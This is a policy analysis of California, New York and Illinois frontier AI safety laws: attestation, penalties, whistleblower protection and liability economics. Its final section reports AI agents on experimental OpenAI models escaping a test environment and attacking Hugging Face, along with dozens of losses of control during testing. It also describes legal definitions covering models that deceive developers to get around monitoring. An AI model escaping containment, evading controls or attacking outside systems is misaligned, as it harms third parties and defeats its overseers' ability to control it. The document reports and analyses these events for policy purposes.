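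Wiener made the largest cuts in August, which Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. Developers would send "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, no longer under penalty of perjury. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

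The standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Under the first, a developer had to be able to vouch for the model itself. If no reliable test existed for some ability, it might have been unable to do that, and the missing evidence would have counted against release, as it does under pre-approval. The new standard judges the developer's conduct instead, so a company that ran sensible tests and missed a danger has still taken care. A developer without a reliable test could do what a reasonable developer would do and go ahead.

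Some changes strengthened the bill. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by both houses, moved the first audits forward to 2026. It also extended the ban on unreasonably risky models from commercial and public use to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, including a developer's own research. The developer would have had to assess the model before such use, but could have sent its statement to the attorney general up to 30 days afterwards.

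| Version in 2024 | The developer's own decision | What went to the state | Who could withhold permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Whether it can make a positive safety determination | Sworn certificate of that finding; annual certificate otherwise | Nobody |
| 5 June | Whether to claim a limited duty exemption | Sworn certificate of the exemption; sworn annual certificate otherwise | Nobody |
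| 18 June, committee proposal | Whether the model poses an unreasonable risk | Sworn certificate within 30 days of release, then every year | From 2028, a private auditor with state accreditation |
| As passed in August | Whether the model poses an unreasonable risk | Unsworn statement within 30 days of first use, then every year | Nobody |

In every version, the attorney general could ask a court for an order against a developer that broke the law. The April and June texts mentioned deleting the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The developer could proceed until a judge intervened.

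### The dispute over enforcement before harm

The August amendments followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company wanted the state to require safety protocols but objected to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred.

Its main argument was that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own policy, the first of its kind, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. An agency that had never built frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions, and companies would then put their effort into complying with those. Anthropic also feared that an office with a broad, vague mandate would pursue its own political agenda.

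Anthropic proposed deterrence as an alternative. Developers would publish a protocol, and the state could act if they failed to publish or implement it, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk, but the state could not judge the protocol's contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist had used the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically prevent an attacker from using its product, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help one.

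The argument from inexperience is persuasive, because an early mistake in a statute can last for years. The argument from deterrence is less convincing, because a company can pay damages only up to what it owns or has insured, and the worst disasters these bills address could cost far more. Anthropic also expected its plan to appeal to sceptics, who "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril, but most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in that choice.

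Wiener and his supporters answered that waiting for harm would defeat the purpose. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill covered models larger than any yet trained, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in them without testing. The committee added that seven leading companies had already promised the White House similar tests and security measures in July 2023. If they meant to keep those promises, a legal duty should have added little burden. Anthropic could fairly reply that a law is harder to revise than a company's own promise when the company learns something new, because the legislature has to be persuaded.

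The amendments adopted much of what Anthropic had proposed, but not all of it. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company was still worried about two ways the state could enforce the bill before any harm had occurred: the Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. Anthropic also accepted that more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, or August 2026 at the earliest.

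### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not object to licensing, which the bill did not contain, or base the veto on Anthropic's distinction between enforcement before and after harm.

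Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a developer deployed a model. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about actual systems and could keep pace with the technology.

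Newsom's first objection has some merit, since computation is an imperfect measure of danger. But it is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also uses a computation threshold, so it covers smaller models no better. His second objection applies better to risks such as biased hiring software than to help with a biological weapon, where the ability itself is the danger and it hardly matters where the model is normally used.

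### From the veto to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked for a new policy from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

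The report accepted much of the 2023 diagnosis, including the possibility of severe and irreversible harm, but recommended a different remedy. It called for companies to disclose their safety practices, outsiders to be able to check them, employees to be protected when they raised concerns, and the government to collect incident reports. It did not propose a licence and took no position on any particular bill. It argued that policymakers knew too little about what happened inside the companies and needed better evidence first. This supports disclosure as a first step but does not establish that disclosure is enough, and a government that relies on companies for its evidence may wait a long time for evidence against them.

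Wiener turned the recommendations into SB 53, which initially went somewhat further than the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions he had made by September "to address opposition concerns". He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models in internal use, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

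The experts had recommended transparency together with outside verification. Without the audits, nobody independent has to check a developer's disclosures, which makes them less useful.

Much of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Developers decide what goes in their frameworks, the bill creates no new AI regulator, cloud companies do not have to investigate their customers, and developers have 15 days to report most incidents, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. But SB 53 omits what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which would have made developers share liability when a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but California gave up most enforcement before harm without adding the stronger deterrent that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

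New York took a similar course, starting with a stricter bill. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 with a yearly outside audit and a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was still in the bill when both houses passed it in June. Like SB 1047, the bill set a legal standard for release and left developers to decide whether their models met it, but they could be sued if they got it wrong.

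Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and most of the replacement text came from SB 53. The final version drops the audit and the ban and lowers the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul argued that the changes would give the country's two leading technology states one standard, which Congress might also adopt. That is a reason for New York's law to match California's, but it does not show that the stricter provisions were wrong, and California could equally have moved towards New York.

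### Arguments and lobbying

Companies argued in public that strict rules would slow innovation, help China, burden open-source developers and create a patchwork of state laws. They also lobbied for the changes, and the documents contain clearer evidence of lobbying's effect on some outcomes than on others.

SB 53 offers the clearest evidence, because a legislative committee attributed the cuts to opposition concerns. At that point, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further amendments. The record does not show which group obtained which change, or whether legislators also found the arguments persuasive.

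The August amendments to SB 1047 match several of Anthropic's written requests, including removing the Division, the perjury penalty and a rule on uniform prices. Tech Policy Press wrote in its bill tracker that the changes came "after industry engagement". Other opponents objected to the bill as a whole. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal.

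Opposition also came from Wiener's own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but left substantial problems in its basic design. Their letter and Nancy Pelosi's public criticism made a veto politically easier for Newsom. None of this proves that lobbying caused the veto, which also disappointed powerful supporters of the bill, including Hollywood actors and Elon Musk.

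Hochul also faced a different kind of pressure. In November 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited her decision, a political fund called Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Bores, who was by then running for Congress. The fund had more than $100 million, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too. Any influence the campaign had on Hochul's amendments can only be inferred from the timing.

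The bills of 2026 have not clearly followed this pattern. The Ban Superintelligence Act still contains its permits. The September Senate draft relies on a power to block unsafe models, and there is no good evidence that either it or the Illinois bill ever had an approval requirement that was later dropped. Illinois enacted its yearly audit requirement ten months after California gave up the idea.

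## How is an attestation meant to hold a developer to account?

Attestation leaves the safety decision to the developer, so its force depends on what happens when a developer breaks its word. In all three states with frontier AI laws, the attorney general can sue a large developer for a fine if it violates its safety framework or misdescribes a model's risk.

### How a promise becomes binding

Suppose a company's framework promises to test every finished model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and not to release any model that scores above 60 out of 100 without extra safeguards. If this were only a voluntary policy, the company could ignore it when a rival launched a better product, and would mostly risk embarrassment. Under the California provision that Public.Law reproduces, the company would violate the law if it gave a model that scored 70 a release without those safeguards,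 even if the model never harmed anyone.

The state does not have to show that 60 was the right limit or that the model was dangerous. Publication also lets people outside government hold the company to its word. Researchers, competitors and the company's own junior staff can read the promise, and some may be able to notice a breach.

The transparency report ties the general promise to a particular model. A company that skipped the biological test can leave the test out of the report, and a careful reader may notice. Or it can claim to have run the test and risk a fine for lying.

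Redactions make such gaps harder to spot. In all three states, developers may remove whatever is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of what they removed, as far as those concerns allow. Some redactions are sensible, since the questions in a biological test could help an attacker. But no official has to approve redactions, and a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. Developers must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still demand it later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the outside auditor will see the unredacted documents, while the state receives the audit report with redactions.

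### What a developer may not say

The three laws contain the same two prohibitions. They bar every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk its models pose or about how it manages that risk. They also bar a large developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Both prohibitions exempt statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

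Both prohibitions reach beyond the documents the law requires, so a statement in an executive's interview or a company blog post could violate them. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that companies would be safer saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The worry is fair for optional speech, because a large developer cannot stay silent in its transparency report but can discourage its researchers from discussing worrying results anywhere else. The exemption should protect honest researchers, although a cautious legal department may not want to rely on it.

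California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the fine according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. These limits also apply when a developer breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or fails to publish a compliant document. The penalty clauses do not specify how to count violations. If a company makes the same false statement in a report, a blog post and a filing, a court might find one violation or three.

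The law prohibits every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold could therefore break the law without facing a fine under it.

Under both the New York State Senate's text and the Illinois act, a developer that gives false information in its registration form faces the same $1,000-a-day penalty as one that fails to register, until it corrects the information.

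### Who signs, who reports and who sues

None of the three laws requires a named executive to sign the framework or the transparency report. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 did require an executive's signature on its annual certificate. The main contact on the New York and Illinois registration forms is responsible only for receiving official inquiries. Illinois requires one signature, from the lead auditor, who certifies the results of the audit. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of following its framework and given them enough authority.

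A large company can publish a false statement without anyone knowingly lying, because many people contribute to it. The researcher who found a test inconclusive may never read the published report, and the person who wrote that the risk was low may never have seen the test. Requiring an executive to sign the statement gives that executive a personal reason to ask whether it is true. Since 2002, American securities law has similarly required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its periodic financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

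Officials can compare incident reports with a developer's earlier statements. In California, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If a company has written that its monitoring is reliable and then reports that a model disabled that monitoring, the attorney general has a reason to ask what the company knew when it made the earlier statement. However, the developer writes both documents and first decides whether an event meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The public can also report incidents but will rarely know about those inside a company.

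Employees are more likely to know when a developer has made a false safety statement or broken its own framework. California already protected workers who reported a breach of the law. SB 53 made both of these unlawful, so the older protection now covers any employee who reports them to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this expansion of what employees can report as the law's major success for whistleblowers. "Covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

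The Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces gives employees who report problems fairly strong protection on paper. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints with officers and directors every quarter. Once directors have read a complaint that a test result was wrong, the company will find it hard to claim the good-faith exemption if it repeats that result.

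The Institute for Law & AI also identifies weaknesses in the protections, which leave out outside evaluators and contractors, whom developers often use for safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must have reasonable cause to believe that it meets the definition of catastrophic risk, and few people can estimate whether a flaw might kill 51 people or 49. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state may still protect more people because, by the institute's account, its general law already covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

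Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Officials can obtain internal messages and unredacted test results through an investigation, but they need a reason to open one. They may never have one if the public report looks satisfactory and nobody inside the company complains.

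### What an enforcer has to prove

Suppose the company claims in its transparency report that it tested the finished model, when it tested only an earlier, weaker version. Several kinds of law might apply, and each requires different proof.

Perjury is the hardest to establish. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person swore to the statement and knew it was false. An executive who trusted a mistaken colleague has not committed perjury. The three laws do not put frameworks or transparency reports under penalty of perjury, so a false one does not expose anyone to that charge.

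To obtain a civil penalty, the attorney general normally has to show only that the statement was more likely than not materially false or misleading. The prohibitions do not mention whether the company knew this. A statement is exempt if it was both honest and reasonable, so a sincere but careless belief is no defence. The statutes do not specify who has to prove the exemption, though courts usually require the party claiming an exemption to prove it.

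California requires more proof in some less dangerous industries. Cigarette makers must certify that their products meet a fire-safety standard, but the $10,000 penalty for a false certificate applies only if the maker "knowingly" made it, according to *Laws, Regulations and Annotations*, published by the state's tax agency, CDTFA.

Proving that a company broke its framework should be easier still, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements. A company that honestly forgot to run a promised test has still failed to comply, although a court would presumably set a lower fine.

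Investors may also have a claim if a false safety statement affected the value of their shares. In an ordinary fraud case, they have to prove that the company intentionally or recklessly misled them about something important to a reasonable investor, and that they lost money by relying on the statement. Liability is stricter for the documents in a public share offering. Buyers of those shares do not have to prove intent, and the executives and directors who sign the documents can be personally liable. Damages depend on investors' losses, which could reach billions of dollars at a company of this size. But a model can endanger the public without affecting the share price.

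Akerman, another law firm, loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, because both require disclosure and leave readers to judge what they learn. The comparison is less apt for who bears the harm, because a person who distrusts a developer's safety framework can't avoid a pandemic that the developer's model helps cause in the way that an investor who distrusts a prospectus can avoid buying the shares.

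Consumer-protection law usually requires no proof of intent. The main issue is whether the statement was likely to mislead ordinary customers. The California Attorney General lists a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for unfair business practices. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* sets the same limit for false advertising and also lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue, so a case does not depend on the Attorney General alone. California courts have sometimes counted each deceived person as a separate violation, so penalties for deceiving 400 customers could reach $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. It is difficult to connect a safety report with a sale, however, because few people choose a chatbot for its score on a biological test.

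The unfair-practices law also covers any "unlawful" business act, so it might apply to the start-up whose false statement SB 53 forbids but does not fine. In *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, the law firm Hinshaw expects considerable enforcement of New York's newly strengthened consumer law by the attorney general. The New York and Illinois AI acts create no private right to sue, but they leave other legal duties intact. Akerman considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use a breach of the Illinois act to support a consumer-protection claim.

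| Type of claim | What the enforcer must prove about the speaker's state of mind | Who can bring it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury in California | The person knew that the sworn statement was false | Public prosecutors | Four years in prison |
| Civil penalty under the three AI laws | No knowledge, but the exemption protects honest and reasonable statements | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |
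| Ordinary securities fraud | Intent or recklessness | Investors and federal authorities | Investors' losses, and penalties in government cases |
| Unfair practices or false advertising in California | Usually no intent | The attorney general and local prosecutors, and in some cases customers | $2,500 per violation in government cases |

### When a false statement pays

A company that cared only about money would gain from a false statement whenever

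G > p × (F + L)

where G is the extra profit from the false statement, p is the chance that the state detects and proves it, F is the fine, and L is the total of the other losses that would follow, such as damages and lost customers.

The fines are small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $185 million a day. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes.

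These comparisons exaggerate the temptation to lie because they use revenue instead of G, the profit from one release that the company would have lost by telling the truth. Most customers would have paid the company anyway, and serving them costs money.

In a hypothetical case, an honest report would delay a model's release by 30 days. Releasing the model on time would raise revenue by 1% over those 30 days, and half of the increase would be profit. A company of this size would therefore gain about $28 million by filing a false report. If the chance of detection were one in four and the fine were $1 million, the company's other losses from being caught would have to exceed about $110 million to make lying unprofitable on average. With a $3 million fine, the figure would be about $108 million.

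On these assumptions, nearly all the deterrence has to come from L rather than from the fine. Those losses could be large if banks and government departments stopped buying from the developer, researchers resigned or investors sued. But they are hard to predict and depend on how many people care about the subject of the lie. A finding of several violations would increase the fine, but without other losses it would take about 110 maximum fines to deter this lie.

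A legislature could link the fine to the gain instead. The California Legislature's *Financial Code section 5310* starts with a $1 million limit too, but allows a higher penalty, up to the amount someone gained or others lost from the violation. Even a fine equal to the gain is too low when detection is uncertain. A company that keeps a $28 million gain three times out of four, and pays it back the fourth time, still profits on average. At those odds, the fine would have to be four times the gain to cancel the expected profit.

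California's False Claims Act, which covers knowingly false claims for payment from the state, comes closer to this because it triples damages. If the state's damages equal the cheat's gain, cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection is above one in three.

The formula leaves out conscience and the fear of personal disgrace. A company may also mislead without consciously deciding to lie, if its staff choose the more flattering wording each time they revise a report. But the size of the penalty also affects how much a company will spend on checking its statements, and a low fine gives it little financial reason to hire another reviewer.

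### Liability after harm and rules before it

Fines for false statements can apply before a disaster. After one, victims may be able to sue the developer for negligence, so a legislature has to decide how far it can rely on those lawsuits. The standard economic analysis is Steven Shavell's. His 1983 working paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether a party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

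Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, r(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. Society would want the company to minimise x + r(x)h. If q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets, a company facing only liability minimises

x + r(x) × q × min(h, y)

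The last part, min(h, y), is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A company with $100 billion in assets and an even chance of being sued would take only as much care to prevent a $1 trillion disaster as a $50 billion loss would justify.

Regulation avoids this problem because the company has to meet the standard regardless of its assets or its chance of being sued. But the regulator in Shavell's model cannot observe the risk each company poses, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. As a result, safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

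Developers know more than state agencies about how their models behave, which favours liability. Disclosure may narrow that gap a little. But governments can know things that developers do not, such as which groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon. Shavell extends his model to include a part of the risk that only the regulator knows. A company that underestimates this part takes too little care, even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

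A leading developer could probably pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, the statutory threshold. A start-up might not be able to, and no developer could pay for a severe pandemic. The risk that a developer cannot pay therefore supports prior regulation most strongly for the largest harms.

A developer might also escape a lawsuit. The victims of a biological attack would have to find the attacker, learn which model had helped, and show that the help made a difference. If the attacker had used a stolen copy, the developer might have no record of the conversations. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible. Published safety reports could help victims show what the developer knew, but only after they had identified the right developer.

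Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. The difference matters less here because there are so few companies to supervise, perhaps a dozen under the Illinois law by Akerman's estimate. Finding qualified examiners may be more difficult than covering their salaries.

These considerations favour some rules before harm as well as liability after it, which is also Shavell's general result. When both apply, the regulator can set a somewhat lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. But if the chance of a lawsuit or the company's assets are very small compared with the danger, liability adds nothing, and the standard has to be as strict as it would be without it.

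Shavell uses "regulation" to mean a standard of care that companies must meet before they engage in an activity. A state could enforce such a standard through licences, inspections or sworn statements, so his analysis does not show that officials should approve each model. The three state laws set no such standard, because each developer decides how much precaution is enough.

A rival Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would also have reduced liability. Under the bill, introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report could have been held liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, and not if it was merely careless. The act that Illinois passed keeps existing duties and remedies in place.

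### Compliance with a weak framework

The main objection to the state laws is that they enforce only what the developer chose to write. Suppose the company in the first example had promised only to consider biological risk before release, and its model scored 95. The company could hold a short meeting, release the model and truthfully report all of this without breaking its framework. A competitor that had set a firm limit of 60 would face a fine for doing the same. Lawyers at both companies would have a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

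The laws limit this only slightly. The state can fine a developer whose framework leaves out a required topic. The framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a requirement that may become more demanding as those standards develop. But a framework can cover every topic and still promise very little, and an audit does not make its promises any stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the auditors in California's dropped requirement would have checked developers against "their own safety protocols", like the Illinois auditor.

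Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment, require particular tests or forbid the release of a model that fails them. The essay also questions whether a $1 million fine would trouble such rich companies, and predicts a bottleneck because the attorney general has hundreds of other priorities. It gives the law an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles: governance, safety, accountability and data stewardship.

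The scores depend on the essay's checklist, which gives laws points for covering matters such as the quality of training data, so they are weak evidence of whether SB 53 would prevent a catastrophe. The essay also gives SB 1047 too much credit, describing it as a ban on models that failed defined safety tests, when the bill left the judgment to developers. And SB 53 can make it unlawful to release a model that fails a test, if the developer's framework rules out releasing it. The criticism about proof is harder to answer, because a company can follow its framework exactly and describe its tests accurately even when the tests are too weak to find the danger.

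The essay cites examples from other fields as grounds for doubt, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to solve a large problem, but not that it had no effect. A fairer test would compare outcomes with and without disclosure.

In reply, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue, as Newsom's expert group did in 2025, that lawmakers need better evidence first. They see SB 53 as a first step that will produce the evidence later rules need. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

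The reply is strongest when the weakness is visible in the framework. If four developers publish firm limits for biological risk and a fifth promises only to consider the matter, legislators can see the difference and copy the better rule. If someone later sued the fifth for negligence, a court might also treat the other four developers' practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Without publication, the fifth developer's vague promise might never become known.

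Attestation is weaker when the evidence is hidden or hard to compare. Developers choose their own tests, so a low score at one company may reflect an easier test than a high score at another. The states also keep the internal-use summaries and individual incident reports from the public. Legislators could therefore collect documents for several years and still not know which developer's model was the most dangerous.

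The case for collecting evidence first also depends on how much damage a mistake could do in the meantime. After a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, a legislature could study what the developer had disclosed and tighten the law before the next attack. But an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could use the evidence.

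## What has happened since developers began attesting?

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The leading developers had published frameworks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of ignoring its own, and the state had sued OpenAI under older laws. No suit under SB 53's penalty clause had become public.

### What developers have published and filed

Most large developers had published safety frameworks before the law took effect. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI issued theirs after promising to do so at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their older policies and wrote new documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as voluntary. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework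 in May 2026 alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

When a developer has both a the framework SB 53 requires and a voluntary policy, it is harder to tell which promises are binding. California can fine a large developer for not following its required framework, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. A cautious company therefore has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy. It would still have to describe that policy truthfully, because the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers anything the company says.

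Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in its new framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the company would assign the model a tier from one to three, each with its own safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice names the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with both California and Europe in mind.

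There is no public record of what developers have filed with California's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent the office about three summaries of its internal-use assessments by December, but outsiders cannot see the summaries or find out who sent them. The office has also released nothing about critical safety incidents. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the office's anonymised incident summaries begin only in 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many incident reports it has received, if any. And because California does not require developers to register, there is no official list to check for companies that have failed to publish a framework.

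### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers in any major release since it published the framework. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with its models, had no sections for the four risks and did not mention the tiers.

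OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

That answer works better for some risks than for others. The public learns at least as much from a "critical" cyber rating as it would from a tier. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI cannot substitute Preparedness results for a tier on that risk. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it kept its promise to assess the models, and the dispute would be about whether its transparency reports left out assessments that the law required it to summarise. OpenAI could also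 argue that California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation, although SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework as written.

The Midas Project had made an earlier accusation in February, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk, and the group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A court could settle such a question, but only the Attorney General can bring the case. He has not publicly taken up either complaint, so OpenAI's reading stands for now.

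The September allegation is easier to check because any reader can look for a tier in a system card. This is one reason to publish specific promises.

### The Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

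Many people would expect an AI safety law to cover this incident, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin relays the same conclusion from Politico. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a December bill to strengthen the law, says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold.

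The uncertainty comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of it requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of those here. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and a lawyer could argue either way on three points about whether it applies. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception. The clause also excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour, and OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, though presumably not one meant to make its models attack another company. Finally, the deception has to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law provides no way to measure.

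SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have required a report. Its reportable events included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

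OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, a problem that a wider definition would not have solved. The state's later lawsuit alleges that the company learned of it from Hugging Face days afterwards. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an expert who suspected that such rules would also hold back competitors with less money. The expert may be right, but the incident is still good evidence for requiring monitoring.

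The number of known cases has kept growing. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of "misaligned activity" by its models. According to the lawsuit, the company later told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's reading of the threshold is right, California's first yearly total, due in January 2027, could leave out all of these incidents.

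### The state's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

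The California Attorney General's Office is seeking penalties, but the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition statute and public nuisance law instead of SB 53. The unfair competition statute covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case.

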